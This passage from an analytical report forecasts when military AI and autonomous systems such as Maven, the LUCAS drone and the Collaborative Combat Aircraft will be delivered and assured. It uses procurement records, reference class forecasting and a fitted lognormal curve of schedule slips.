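Ukraine has put more AI on drones than most countries, but that AI performs only narrow functions. Steckler reports that one company sells guidance modules for $300 each. AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent, although the strikes are still not very precise. All of these drones need at least one human pilot, and the company's head called the state of swarming "overstated" in January 2026. A forecast that "autonomous drones" will be in use by a given year could already be true of the last stretch of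 a flight but far from true of a whole mission.

### Comparing the dates

| Programme | First date | Result | Furthest event reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| US deep-strike aircraft | A third unmanned by 2010 | None in 2010 | None |
| US ground combat vehicles | A third unmanned by 2015 | None in regular units in 2015 | Demonstrated |
| Indian long-endurance drone | August 2016 | Short of the requirement in 2020 | Demonstrated |
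| Maven, first algorithms | End of 2017 | Early December 2017 | Used in operations, and routine by 2026 |
| MQ-28, first flight | 2020 | February 2021 | Demonstrated |
| Kızılelma, first flight | 2023 | December 2022 | Demonstrated |
| Replicator | Thousands by August 2025 | Hundreds | Delivered in part |
| CCA, production contracts | October 2026 | June 2026 | Contracted for production |
| CCA, 150 aircraft | End of the decade | Not yet due | Contracted for production |
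| British targeting web | 2027 | Not yet due | Announced |

Four of these dates, for putting vehicles into service or finishing their development, have passed, and governments missed all four. The three vehicle dates that programmes kept or nearly kept were for a contract or a first flight. Vehicle programmes have tended to reach such milestones on time, so the CCA's early contracts are good news but weak evidence about when squadrons will have the aircraft.

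Software for analysts has a perfect record in the table, but that record rests on one project, Maven. Even if only a third of such projects kept their first date, one picked at random would have a one in three chance of being on time. Maven was also not a random pick, since the Pentagon has had hundreds of AI projects and Maven became famous partly because it worked.

The physical reasons for expecting a difference are stronger than the count. Maven began with more drone video than analysts could watch, and a person could correct a wrong label before anyone acted on it. An autonomous vehicle has to make the right decisions while moving, often in places where nobody has collected data. Steckler points out that Waymo has more than 500,000 hours of driving data from the places where its self-driving cars operate and still needs remote staff to help them through difficult situations. Fixing one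 fault can also cause another. When developers trained self-driving cars on crash data, the cars had more accidents because they swerved too sharply to avoid them.

On the public evidence, none of the programmes has reached assurance. It is too early for the CCAs, and both the number of Replicator drones and their test results are secret. Maven has the most users and the longest service, so it should be the easiest to assure. That would require accuracy figures for the current version in each kind of terrain, and a rule for when those figures expire. The most detailed public figures are still those from 2024, when Maven's success rate at recognising tanks fell by half in snow.

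## Reasons military AI might arrive sooner than the record suggests

Governments have recently put some new weapons into use within months, and AI has advantages that tanks and fighters lacked. Commercial firms develop the core technology, copies of it cost almost nothing, and AI now writes a great deal of software. If these advantages are large enough, forecasts based on old slip ratios will give dates that are too late.

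### The LUCAS drone

The best American example is LUCAS (Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System), a drone with a range of about 500 miles that destroys itself when it hits its target. The Pentagon unveiled it in July 2025, and American forces first used it in combat on 28 February 2026, the day the Iran war began (Simkins, 2026, *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone*). The seven months between unveiling and combat use "shattered traditional defense acquisition models", according to the U.S. Army's *Indiana Guard innovation accelerates timeline for combat attack system*.

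The work began well before July 2025, though. In an interview for *How America's Shahed-136 Kamikaze Drone Clone Suddenly Became An "Indispensable" Weapon* (Altman, 2026), Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities policy until 2024, said the idea reached his desk in May 2024. Counting from then, LUCAS took about 21 months to reach combat. The manufacturer, SpektreWorks, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025, but the money came from a fund for projects that have finished development, so counting from that contract leaves out the development time.

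Even LUCAS, which took 21 months, benefited from earlier work. SpektreWorks adapted it from an existing target drone that imitated Iran's Shahed-136, a design Iran had got working long before. Still, 21 months is very quick compared with the average of 132 months for the American programmes in GAO's latest assessment that reached IOC, although most of those were far larger projects.

LUCAS may also have missed a deadline. According to TechSpot's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, it was first part of a Biden-era plan to field thousands of autonomous weapons, and officials chose it over more mature systems when it was still a mock-up. If that plan was Replicator, the drones were due by August 2025, and the first squadron was not made public until December. TechSpot gives the deadline as August 2024, which would make LUCAS even later.

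### What LUCAS had reached when it went to war

*U.S. Launches One-Way-Attack Drone Force in the Middle East* (CENTCOM, 2025) announced on 3 December 2025 that CENTCOM, the American military command for the Middle East, had formed a squadron of LUCAS one-way attack drones in the region. On the same day, *Low-cost combat attack system tested at U.S. Army Yuma Proving Ground* (Schauer, 2025) described trials of the drone in Arizona. Testers were flying it with inert payloads because nobody had yet built its planned warhead. Colonel Nicholas Law, who directs experiments for the Pentagon's research office, said they were taking "baby steps" before safety certification. American forces used the drone in combat 87 days after the announcement.

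CENTCOM's drones may have carried a different warhead that had passed its own tests. Defense-Aerospace's *Marines Test LUCAS Shahed-136-Style One-Way Attack Drones at Yuma* (2025) notes that the command did not disclose their payloads. The dates show that the squadron deployed before a large part of the drone's testing was done, but they do not prove that anyone fired an untested weapon.

The Pentagon also had very few LUCAS drones. DefenseScoop's *DOD's arsenal of LUCAS drones 'in the dozens' amid their combat debut* reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said during the war that the stock was in the dozens and the factory was not yet in full-rate production. At about $35,000 each, the $30 million contract would buy at most 857. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was still planning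 mass production in mid-March.

Output seems to have grown since. TechSpot reports that the Pentagon has chosen five manufacturers, each set up to build about 300 a month, which would total about 18,000 a year. Seapower's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026) reports that the Pentagon announced in November that it had delivered more than 25,000 systems to CENTCOM during 2026. But that total includes both drones and counter-drone equipment, so it is not a count of LUCAS.

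CENTCOM's commander called the drone indispensable. Defence officials also said that LUCAS strikes had contributed to an 83 per cent fall in Iranian drone attacks early in the war, but American forces were hitting hundreds of targets a day with other weapons, so the figure does not isolate LUCAS's contribution. TechSpot notes that Iran's air defences were already damaged and that there was little of the satellite-navigation jamming that the military expects in a war with China. An assurance case based on Iran would not carry over to the Pacific. In October 2026 the army's plan for using the drone there and in Europe was still "taking shape" (Trevithick and Altman, 2026, *The Army's Plan For Employing LUCAS Kamikaze Drones Against Its Adversaries*).

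LUCAS is weaker evidence about AI than its description as an autonomous drone suggests. In December 2025, testers had not started on automated target recognition. DefenseScoop reports that Shield AI says its software "will" become the drone's AI pilot and let groups of the drones coordinate. The public record therefore supports early delivery in small numbers and early use in operations only for a simple version of the weapon. There is no public evidence yet that LUCAS is assured, and Horowitz himself told Altman that any such weapon needs testing to prove that it works reliably.

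According to TechSpot, officials credited Hegseth's abolition of the Pentagon's joint requirements process for the quick deployment. He abolished it in August 2025, after the drone's public showing and more than a year after work on it began, so the change may have helped, but only in the last few months.

### Ukraine's approval times

According to Steckler, Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve an unmanned system before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 and now takes as little as two weeks. Oleksii Reznikov said as defence minister that approving one or two drones used to take up to two years (Egypt Independent, *Ukraine’s army says its drone approval process has been streamlined*). Mykhailo Fedorov, who later became defence minister, said in October 2023 that the wait had fallen from as much as several months to a few days (Ukrainska Pravda, 2023). The two officials' figures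 differ, perhaps because they were timing different steps or used different starting points, but both described a very large cut.

Approval is only one stage. Ukrainian companies design and build early versions with their own money, so the military first sees a working prototype, according to CSIS's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance*. In India, the official schedule would usually include that earlier work, because a state laboratory does it. After approval, a maker still needs a contract. Of the drone types Ukraine approved in 2024, 41 per cent got a first ministry contract within three months, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *The Ministry of Defence expedites the procurement process*. The rest waited longer or got no contract.

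Pilots then have to learn to fly the drone, and soldiers told Steckler that reaching even a minimal level takes about three months. If approval takes two weeks and the contract and training take three months each, the whole sequence takes about six and a half months. Under Ukraine's old two-year approval process, with the other stages taking just as long, it would have taken 30 months.

Ukraine's buying system also avoids much of the requirement churn in the Indian audits. Units order directly from certified makers through a state marketplace, without a requirement document, and change supplier when something works better. *West has luxury of studying how modern warfare works* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports that makers get live data on hits, distances and types of failure. When conditions at the front change, a unit buys a different drone, so nobody has to redesign a half-finished one.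 Units also have many suppliers to choose from. *Ministry of Defence streamlines weapons codification* (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence) reports that the number of Ukrainian drone makers has grown from seven at the start of the invasion to more than 500.

Even so, Ukraine was still removing paperwork in the fifth year of the war. On 2 March 2026 the government stopped requiring proof of urgent need before it would list a product for military purchase, according to Sayenko Kharenko's *Ukraine simplifies the codification of military products*. Manufacturers can now approve their own technical specifications, and the government has dropped some duplicate ammunition tests, as Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defence changes approach to codification and speeds up arms procurement* reports.

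The two-week approvals bring forward delivery and operational use. For cheap drones, they can also bring forward something close to reliable fielding, because thousands of monitored flights quickly show which models fail. This works less well for autonomy. Steckler argues that commanders tolerate unreliable equipment much less when no human is flying it. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, and the fast approvals therefore mostly cover products whose operators make up for the machine's mistakes.

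### Israel and China

Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down short-range rockets, is an older example. The defence ministry chose the design in February 2007, a few months after a war in which Hezbollah fired thousands of rockets into Israel. The system shot down its first rocket 50 months later, in April 2011. Its task is narrow, since it can ignore any rocket heading for open ground. Militants in Gaza also kept firing rockets, which gave the system's operators hundreds of real trials within a few years.

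Of these cases, Iron Dome comes closest to early assurance, because anyone can see whether a rocket gets through. Even so, the physicist Theodore Postol argued that the true interception rate was far below the one Israel gave, since damaging an incoming rocket does not always destroy its warhead. If analysts can disagree about whether an interception worked, it will be harder still for them to agree on how often a planning assistant gives good advice.

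China's J-20 stealth fighter first flew in January 2011. In September 2017, 80 months later, the defence ministry announced that it was in service. India's Tejas took 186 months from first flight to first squadron. China seems to have saved time partly by accepting early J-20s with a substitute engine while work on the intended one continued. China's speed is a reason to expect some states to move from prototype to service faster than India. It isn't evidence that they keep to their schedules, because neither the J-20 nor the GJ-11 drone has a published first target date from which to calculate a slip ratio.

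### What the quick cases had in common

The table compares the conditions behind these cases with those of military AI.

| Condition | In the quick cases | In military AI |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow task | LUCAS flies to a target, and Iron Dome stops rockets | Common in image recognition, rare in agents meant to help a whole headquarters |
| Proven or copied technology | LUCAS copied the Shahed, and Ukrainian makers arrive with prototypes | Common in decision-support software, less so in drones that coordinate with one another |
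| War or the threat of it | Ukraine and Israel were under attack, and LUCAS was ready when a war began | Depends on the country and the year |
| Cheap failure | A lost LUCAS costs about $35,000 | True of small drones and drafting tools, not of choosing targets near civilians |
| Quick feedback | Rockets land or don't, and Ukrainian makers see each hit | Good for recognising vehicles, poor for guessing an enemy's intentions |

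Software that marks vehicles in drone video meets nearly all of these conditions, and Project Maven's first version met its deadline. An agent that helps run a headquarters uses a proven model but lacks a narrow task and quick feedback. A large autonomous aircraft is too expensive to throw away.

War is the least dependable of the listed conditions. American troops in Iraq urgently asked for vehicles that could survive roadside bombs, and Steckler writes that delays of several years led to hundreds of deaths. Haste can also put faulty equipment into service. The B-29 bomber went into production before testing was complete, and during the Second World War more B-29s were lost to engine trouble than to the enemy.

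Like Maven, these cases became well known partly because they worked. A fair base rate would also count the cheap drones that companies offered the Pentagon but no unit ever received.

### Technology that is already built and free to copy

Many projects in GAO's assessment were slow because they started with immature technology. A military that uses a commercial AI model skips that stage, because the company has already paid for the research and millions of people have tried the product. State laboratories have never had this advantage when developing fighter engines. The military also gets a better model every few months without funding the improvement.

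Military AI can also spread faster than hardware because software is easy to copy. A factory has to build every tank, but a military can install an approved program on 1,000 computers almost as easily as on one. The number of Maven users doubled in eight months of 2026, faster than any aircraft fleet could grow.

The remaining work has to be done at each site. Suppose an army wants the same planning assistant in 40 headquarters. Copying the software takes a day, but each headquarters has its own stock records and security rules, so a team needs three weeks to connect the assistant at each one. Two teams would finish in 60 weeks, and ten teams in 12. Military AI might still arrive sooner than the record suggests, because an army can assemble eight more teams much sooner than it can build another aircraft factory.

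Running the copies costs money too. Ukraine's computing capacity is already under strain as it uses more AI for targeting, according to Steckler. The Pentagon has asked for $4.2 billion for its own AI infrastructure, but Congress had not approved the request by August 2026, and data centres take years to build.

Free copying should bring forward delivery and the first use in operations, often by years. It should bring reliable fielding forward by less, and it could delay assurance, because each better model has to be tested again. Onboard autonomy benefits least because, although a drone's software is free to copy, each copy needs its own aircraft, sensors and processor. One manufacturer told Steckler that building drones in the United States costs "literally 100 times" as much, because American weapons cannot use Chinese components.

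### Software that AI writes

AI can also shorten the work that the military still has to do itself. AI companies already depend on AI to build their own products. According to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models wrote more than 90 per cent of the company's new code in September 2026, and that each engineer was adding over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. If military programmers gained even a tenth of that increase, writing software would stop being a major cause of delay.

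The Pentagon wants this to happen. An instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 calls AI-assisted development a "significant force multiplier" and tells the armed services to use it, as Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports. The rules come with conditions:

- Developers must treat AI-written code as "unverified input" and remain responsible for it.
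- The code goes through the same review and security tests as code that people write.
- A person must approve any AI-written change to functions that affect security or safety.
- Each project must keep a record of the AI models, versions and main datasets it used.

These rules leave the writing free to speed up and keep the checking in place. The effect on a schedule depends on how much of it consists of writing code. If p is that share and AI makes the writing s times faster, a project planned for T months takes:

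new duration = T × (1 − p + p / s)

For a project planned to take 24 months:

| Share spent writing code | Writing 5 times faster | Writing takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 19.2 months | 18 months |
| 50% | 14.4 months | 12 months |
| 75% | 9.6 months | 6 months |

With faster programming, a software project that spends three-quarters of its time on code could finish in less than half the planned time. A two-year drone project that spends a quarter of its time on code would save less than five months, and even instant programming would save only six.

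The formula also assumes that the other work stays the same, but it might grow. Suppose four months of the 50 per cent project go on reviewing code. If AI doubles the amount of code and reviewing takes twice as long, the project needs 18.4 months instead of 14.4. AI tools may take over some of that reviewing, but much of a weapon's code affects safety, so people will have to approve many of the changes.

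The results from the laboratories are also uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that in October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent at writing the code that serves models. An AI company also controls its own systems and can usually undo a bad change within hours, whereas a military team often has to work on a closed network with old software that it did not write and is sometimes not allowed to see.

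If AI keeps improving at its current rate, a forecast that looks several years ahead should assume that it will do nearly all routine military programming, but not that trials will shrink in proportion. Faster programming might have finished the Tejas Mk1A's software sooner, but the air force would still have wanted its missile firings. AI-written code should therefore bring forward the first delivery more than it speeds up assurance, where it would mainly help testers write scenarios and repair faults.

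### Steckler's eight barriers

Steckler makes the fullest case that the American military will adopt AI slowly. He uses autonomous drones as his example, groups the causes of delay into eight kinds, and asks which would persist in a total war against an equal opponent such as China.

| Barrier | An example | In a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Small drones cannot carry the computers that the best models need | More money and talent would help, but not with every problem |
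| Cultural inertia | Officers prefer the crewed aircraft on which they built their careers | Weakens after early losses |
| Bureaucracy | Replicator had to use each service's existing contracts | Speeds up |
| Politics | Congress has for years stopped the air force from retiring an old drone | Mostly disappears |
| Industry | American drones depend on China for batteries and rare earths | The hardest shortages remain |
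| Testing | Testing takes 21 per cent of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft | Speeds up, to a minimum standard |
| Integration | Air traffic controllers cannot manage skies full of drones | Remains difficult |
| Human oversight | Pilots have waited from five minutes to an hour for permission to fire | Speeds up, but commanders keep the decision |

Steckler uses the army's fitness test to show how slowly the army changes in peacetime. It began work on a new test in 2013 and settled on its replacement in June 2025. He argues that changing how a force fights is harder than changing a fitness test. He concludes that war would lift most of the barriers, but possibly too late to matter, because factories, training and doctrine take years to build. He would cut bureaucracy and recruit more people with AI skills, but he would keep some barriers, including strong testing and commanders' accountability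 for the use of force.

His argument has some weaknesses as a basis for predicting dates. It rests on interviews, his own service and well-chosen cases, so it explains why delays happen but doesn't measure how long each one lasts. He also says that autonomous drones are among the hardest uses of AI and that software is simpler to build and spread. The industrial barrier hardly applies to a planning assistant, and the technical barrier applies less each year. But culture, integration and the need for trust apply to every kind of military AI, and better models will not remove them automatically, since a warship captain who distrusts an update can leave it uninstalled however good it is.

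The barriers also overlap in time, like the causes of the Tejas Mk1A's delay, so removing only one may not save any time. Replicator avoided much of the development work by buying existing drones, but still fell short of its goal.

### How fast organisations can change

Steckler draws on Horowitz, the official who pushed for LUCAS, whose adoption-capacity theory explains why better technology alone may not bring the dates forward. The theory holds that how fast a military adopts a technology depends on its cost and on how much the organisation must change to use it. LUCAS fits the theory well. It was cheap, and CENTCOM needed only one new squadron, which launched the drones much as other units launch missiles. Pairing Apache helicopters with Shadow drones required pilots to work differently in the cockpit, and failed after a decade.

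On this theory, AI that does part of an existing job should spread quickly, and AI that changes who makes decisions should spread slowly. But AI may reduce the amount of change needed. Staff can instruct an agent in ordinary language, so they need less training than a drone pilot does. That should help with everyday use, but before relying on an agent, a commander still has to decide who is responsible when it is wrong.

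The political scientist Jeffrey Ding warns against an "innovation fallacy". He argues that a state gains a military advantage by spreading a technology widely, and that inventing it first is not enough. This means the country with the best AI laboratories will not necessarily be the first to have reliable military AI. India has no laboratory to match the American leaders, but it could build on models that others have made. Its timeline may then depend more on how fast its armed services can write doctrine, train staff and connect their data.

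Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a similar argument about society in general in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on people and organisations than on what the models can do. They also see a widening gap between tasks whose results someone can check and open-ended tasks. In a military, recognising a tank is a checkable task, while judging whether an enemy is about to retreat is open-ended. If they are right, the dates for different functions will move further apart as models improve, and a single date for "military AI" will become less useful.

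### The Pentagon's "AI-first" case

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy calls for an "AI-first" force and predicts that AI will redefine military affairs within a decade. Weaver (2026) reports in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* that President Trump told the military in June 2026 to adopt AI faster. There is a serious case for haste, because a rival may not wait and soldiers can die when a useful system comes late as well as when a bad one comes early. Steckler accepts this argument for a nation fighting for its survival.

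The Pentagon can also point out that organisations change. The slow programmes in GAO's averages ran under rules that Hegseth has since abolished, and LUCAS shows that the department can move fast when its leaders want something. Horowitz, who served in the previous administration, agrees, and blames decades of badly aligned incentives for the Pentagon's slowness.

Hegseth is now trying to change those incentives. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that his memo of 5 November 2026 on defences against drones told officials to record any delay or denial of a request as a "risk of inaction". Officials will therefore leave a record when they refuse a request, but may not when they approve a faulty system. This should bring earlier approvals, and units will probably discover more faults, especially after the cuts to the Pentagon's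 testing office.

Hegseth's strategy states that becoming AI-first "requires more than integrating AI into existing workflows" and that the military must reinvent how it operates. Critics such as Horowitz and Ding would say something similar, but they disagree with him about how quickly orders from the top can bring about such a change. A 2011 army report reviewed half a century of attempts to reform American weapons buying and found only minor improvements, which supports the critics. But those reformers did not have a technology that could reach 100,000 users in a few years.

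Orders work best on events that officials control directly. Hegseth can have a contract signed, a system delivered or initial operational capability declared by a chosen date, so forecasts for those events should move earlier under his policies. He has much less control over whether ordinary units come to rely on the system, as shown by the Apache units that left their Shadow drones behind.

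## Making and updating a forecast, with numbers

Orders from senior leaders can bring some dates forward, but a forecaster has to weigh them against a record in which two-thirds of Indian projects ran late. One way to do this is reference class forecasting, in which the forecaster first looks at how similar past projects (the reference class) turned out, then adjusts for what is different about the new one.

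### The planning fallacy

The method goes back to Kahneman and Tversky, two psychologists whose work the Pentagon's research agency was funding. Their *Intuitive Prediction* (1977) described the "planning fallacy", the habit of underestimating how long a project will take even after earlier ones have run late. Planners think through the steps of their own project and seldom ask how long such projects usually last. They also ignore problems such as late deliveries, strikes and bad weather when each is unlikely, although the chance of at least one can be high. Adding a safety margin rarely helps enough, because people keep the new estimate too close to the old one.

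Kahneman once saw this happen in a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Flyvbjerg (2006) retells the story in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*. Team members wrote down estimates of 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40 per cent had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished after eight years, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

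Flyvbjerg turned the idea into a procedure with three steps:

1. Choose a class of past projects, broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to resemble the new one.
2. Work out how the results of those projects were distributed.
3. Place the new project in that distribution.

The British government adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004. Flyvbjerg argues that it corrects for deliberate understatement as well as honest optimism, because it uses results and ignores what the planners believed. This is useful with defence ministries, since outsiders seldom know whether an official believed a date or gave it to win funding.

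*Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) states explicitly that the procedure starts by assuming the new project will do no better or worse than the old ones. The forecaster makes any adjustment afterwards. Flyvbjerg also concedes that a good reference class is harder to find for unfamiliar technology, which makes AI harder to forecast this way.

### How well the method works

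*Reference class forecasting*, by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, reviewed 61 papers on the method and found mostly favourable results. The method improved cost forecasts for 420 public buildings in Turkey. Iceland's road agency had little to gain from it because its estimates were already fairly accurate. Among 57 dams and other hydropower projects financed by the World Bank, it would have stopped some bad projects but also some worth building.

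Most of these papers study the cost of construction and energy projects, so they are only indirect evidence about when weapons will arrive. Some critics in the review also think overruns come more from complexity and honest error than from bias. The cause matters less to a forecaster outside the project, because the record includes the delays whatever caused them, but it would matter if that cause had since gone away.

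Defence projects are still a small part of the research, according to *Improving Defense Projects in Challenging Times* (2026), a Norwegian doctoral thesis. The most useful study is *Delusions of Success* (2022) by Voth, Moseley and Hawpe, analysts at a consultancy that works for the US government. It compared planned and actual dates for 116 major American programmes that began between 1962 and 2012. About three in four reached initial operational capability (IOC) late, and the average overrun was 37.6 per cent.

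They then tried the method on the SM-6, a naval air-defence missile whose planners had allowed 76 months. When the programme began in June 2004, 18 earlier missile programmes had reached IOC, only three of them on schedule. A curve fitted to those 18 overruns implies an even chance that the SM-6 would finish within 95 months and an 80 per cent chance that it would finish within 124; it took 115.

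The test was fair in that it used only programmes that had finished by 2004. But one missile is not enough to check whether events forecast at 80 per cent happen 80 per cent of the time, which would take dozens of such tests.

The table gives the results by type of system, in months from the start of full development to IOC. The last column is the ratio of the two averages.

| Type | Programmes | Average plan | Average result | Ratio |
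|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ships | 17 | 78.8 | 94.7 | 1.20 |
| Missiles | 23 | 69.4 | 92.1 | 1.33 |
| Command, computer and intelligence systems | 29 | 68.3 | 84.5 | 1.24 |
| Vehicles | 7 | 62.3 | 75.6 | 1.21 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 26 | 66.6 | 77.1 | 1.16 |
| Helicopters and similar aircraft | 14 | 65.4 | 82.4 | 1.26 |

The command and computer systems are the closest to decision-support software, and they ran about as late as the rest. So a forecaster shouldn't assume that a project made up mostly of electronics and code will be on time.

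Across all 116 programmes, the average actual duration was 1.23 times the average planned duration, while the average of the programmes' individual ratios was 1.376. This gap means that shorter plans tended to have larger proportional overruns, which is a reason for extra caution about the short schedules that ministries now favour.

Voth and colleagues found no clear improvement over the 50 years, despite many reforms of American weapons buying. They dismissed a slight trend towards longer overruns as too weak to count, although a standard significance test gives only about a 7 per cent chance of a trend that large by luck. Either way, a new reform is not enough reason to expect a programme to finish on time.

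The American figures have one large gap. They cover only programmes that reached IOC, so cancelled ones are missing.

### Fitting a curve to the Indian audit

Of the 178 mission mode projects in the 2022 Indian audit, 59 (33 per cent) had no recorded delay, and 129 (72 per cent) had slip ratios below 2. A forecaster also needs the shares for other slip ratios, and can estimate them by fitting a curve to these figures.

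A lognormal curve suits delays because it can't go below zero and it has a long tail on the late side. If the slip ratio R follows this curve, the logarithm of R follows the ordinary bell curve, with a centre μ and a spread σ. The chance that R is no more than some value r is:

P(R ≤ r) = Φ((ln r − μ) / σ)

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point, which any spreadsheet can calculate. On that curve, 33 per cent lies below −0.436 and 72 per cent lies below 0.597 (using the exact counts). Since ln 1 = 0 and ln 2 = 0.693, the two fixed points give two equations:

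(0 − μ) / σ = −0.436

(0.693 − μ) / σ = 0.597

Subtracting the first from the second gives 0.693 / σ = 1.033, so σ = 0.67. Then μ = 0.436 × 0.67 = 0.29. The median slip ratio is e^0.29, or 1.34. Eighty per cent of projects have a ratio of 2.4 or less, and 90 per cent have a ratio of 3.2 or less.

A curve with two adjustable numbers can always fit two points exactly, so the exact fit is not evidence that the curve is right. A better check is to compare the curve with a figure that was not used to fit it. The curve predicts that about 2 of the 178 projects would have a ratio above 6, and the highest ratio in the audit was exactly 6.

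The curve gives reasonable estimates of how late a project will be, but not of how early. It implies that about 15 projects had delays of less than 16 per cent, but 16 per cent was the smallest delay the auditors reported. It also implies that about 13 projects finished in less than half the planned time, which is hard to believe.

### Updating when a date passes

A project that reaches its due date unfinished can no longer be one of the punctual 33 per cent. The forecaster removes that part of the curve and uses what is left. Half of the remaining 67 per cent is about 33 per cent, so the new median is the point with 33 per cent of the original curve beyond it, which is a ratio of 1.8. In general, for a project still unfinished at ratio t:

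P(R ≤ r, given R > t) = (F(r) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

F is the original curve's chance of finishing by a given ratio.

| What the forecaster knows | Median | 80th percentile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ministry has just approved the project | 1.34 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| The first due date has passed | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| Twice the planned time has passed | 2.8 | 3.9 | 4.9 |

A project planned for 48 months that is still unfinished at month 48 has a median of 38 months to go. If it is still running at month 96, the median is again 38 months. The work done in between shortens the expected remaining time, but a project that has taken twice its planned time is more likely to be one of the badly delayed ones, and the two effects cancel out.

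The last row is the least certain because it depends on the far end of the curve, where there is little to check it against. The table also leaves out anything the forecaster knows about the specific project. If the project has passed its operational tests and needs only a signature, a forecast of 38 months is far too long.

### A worked example: 150 drone wingmen

The US Air Force has a public target for its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) that is not yet due. It says it is on a path to "procure over 150 combat capable CCA by the end of the decade".

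The forecast needs an event, a deadline and a starting date. Here the event is delivery of 150 aircraft, and the deadline is December 2030. The start is June 2026, when the air force awarded contracts for final engineering development as well as production. That leaves 54 months, which is comparable to the Indian mission mode projects, since those normally had less than five years. Multiplying 54 months by the ratios from the Indian curve gives these dates:

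| Chance of delivery by then | Slip ratio | Months | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 1 | 54 | December 2030 |
| 50% | 1.34 | 72 | Mid-2032 |
| 72% | 2 | 108 | Mid-2035 |
| 80% | 2.4 | 127 | Early 2037 |
| 90% | 3.2 | 171 | 2040 |

American missile programmes are a useful check. The SM-6 forecast gave an even chance of finishing within 1.25 times the planned time and an 80 per cent chance of finishing within 1.63 times. Applied to the CCA, those ratios give early 2032 and late 2033. The two countries' records agree closely on the median, but the American dates for the bad cases are much earlier. The American figures leave out cancelled programmes, so their later dates apply only if the CCA survives. A median of about 2032 is fairly solid, while the 2040 date depends heavily on the Indian data.

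#### Allowing for quick programmes

The CCA's early contracts and separate software suggest that it may not belong with the older projects. Suppose there is also a quick class of programmes with a median slip ratio of 1 and a σ of 0.3, so that half finish on time and 99 per cent finish within twice the planned time. These numbers are invented, because nobody has audited a group of such programmes.

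If the forecaster thinks the CCA is equally likely to belong to either class, the chances are simple averages:

- On time: (33% + 50%) / 2 = 42%
- Within twice the plan: (72% + 99%) / 2 = 86%

The median moves from mid-2032 to about May 2031, and the 90th percentile from 2040 to early 2037. The quick class probably deserves at most half the weight, because no autonomous vehicle programme has yet met a target date for entering service.

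The forecaster should update the weights as evidence arrives. If 150 aircraft have not been delivered by the end of December 2030, the weight on the quick class falls from 50 to 43 per cent, because projects in that class are more often on time and the CCA was late. The median delivery date then becomes late 2032, or mid-2034 on the Indian curve alone. If some of the aircraft are still undelivered in mid-2035, the weight on the quick class falls below 4 per cent, and the forecaster should drop that class.

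#### On time and as required

Of DRDO's declared successes, 77 per cent (66 of 86) met all their key objectives. Multiplying by that share gives the chance that the aircraft are both on time and as required:

- Indian curve: 33% × 0.77 = 25%
- Half the weight on the quick class: 42% × 0.77 = 32%

For delivery within twice the planned time, the same step gives 56 and 66 per cent.

#### What the forecast assumes

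Each of these results depends on assumptions that could be wrong, so the table gives an alternative to each of the main ones. The effects are on the Indian curve unless the row mentions the quick class.

| Assumption | Alternative | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "Procure" means that units have the aircraft | It means that the air force has ordered them | The air force could meet its date with many still unbuilt |
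| The decade ends in December 2030 | It ends in December 2029 | The plan is 42 months and the median is early 2031 |
| The clock starts in June 2026 | It starts in April 2024, when the air force chose the two companies | The plan is 80 months and the median is early 2033 |
| All 59 Indian projects without a delay had reached their due dates | 20 of them were still running and not yet due | On time falls to 25%, and the median is early 2033 |
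| Indian projects are a fair guide to an American one | American missiles are a better guide | The 80% date moves from early 2037 to late 2033 |
| The quick class gets half the weight | It gets a quarter | On time is 37% instead of 42% |
| Being on time and meeting objectives are independent | They are linked in some way | Both together could be anywhere from 10% to 33% |
| Only projects that DRDO declared successful count | The 17 other closed projects count as failures | On time and as required falls to 21% |

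Independence is the hardest assumption to judge, because punctuality and quality could be positively or negatively correlated. Good management might produce aircraft that are both on time and sound. But a programme could also meet its date by dropping objectives, and then the aircraft delivered on time would be worse than average.

The forecast also assumes that delay in building 150 aircraft resembles delay in finishing a laboratory project or reaching a first IOC. Production has its own problems, such as parts shortages, but it is more predictable than development.

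Every alternative that produces a number puts the probability of delivering 150 aircraft by December 2030 below 50%. The evidence doesn't support an estimate more precise than about one in three, perhaps a bit better.

### Signs that should move a forecast

A forecast starts with the reference class, but knowledge of the particular project should still count. Kahneman and Tversky proposed a rule for how much. A publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while similar books average 4,000. The publisher thinks they could pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80 per cent of the time. That success rate gives 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, a rough measure of how far to trust the publisher's estimate. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

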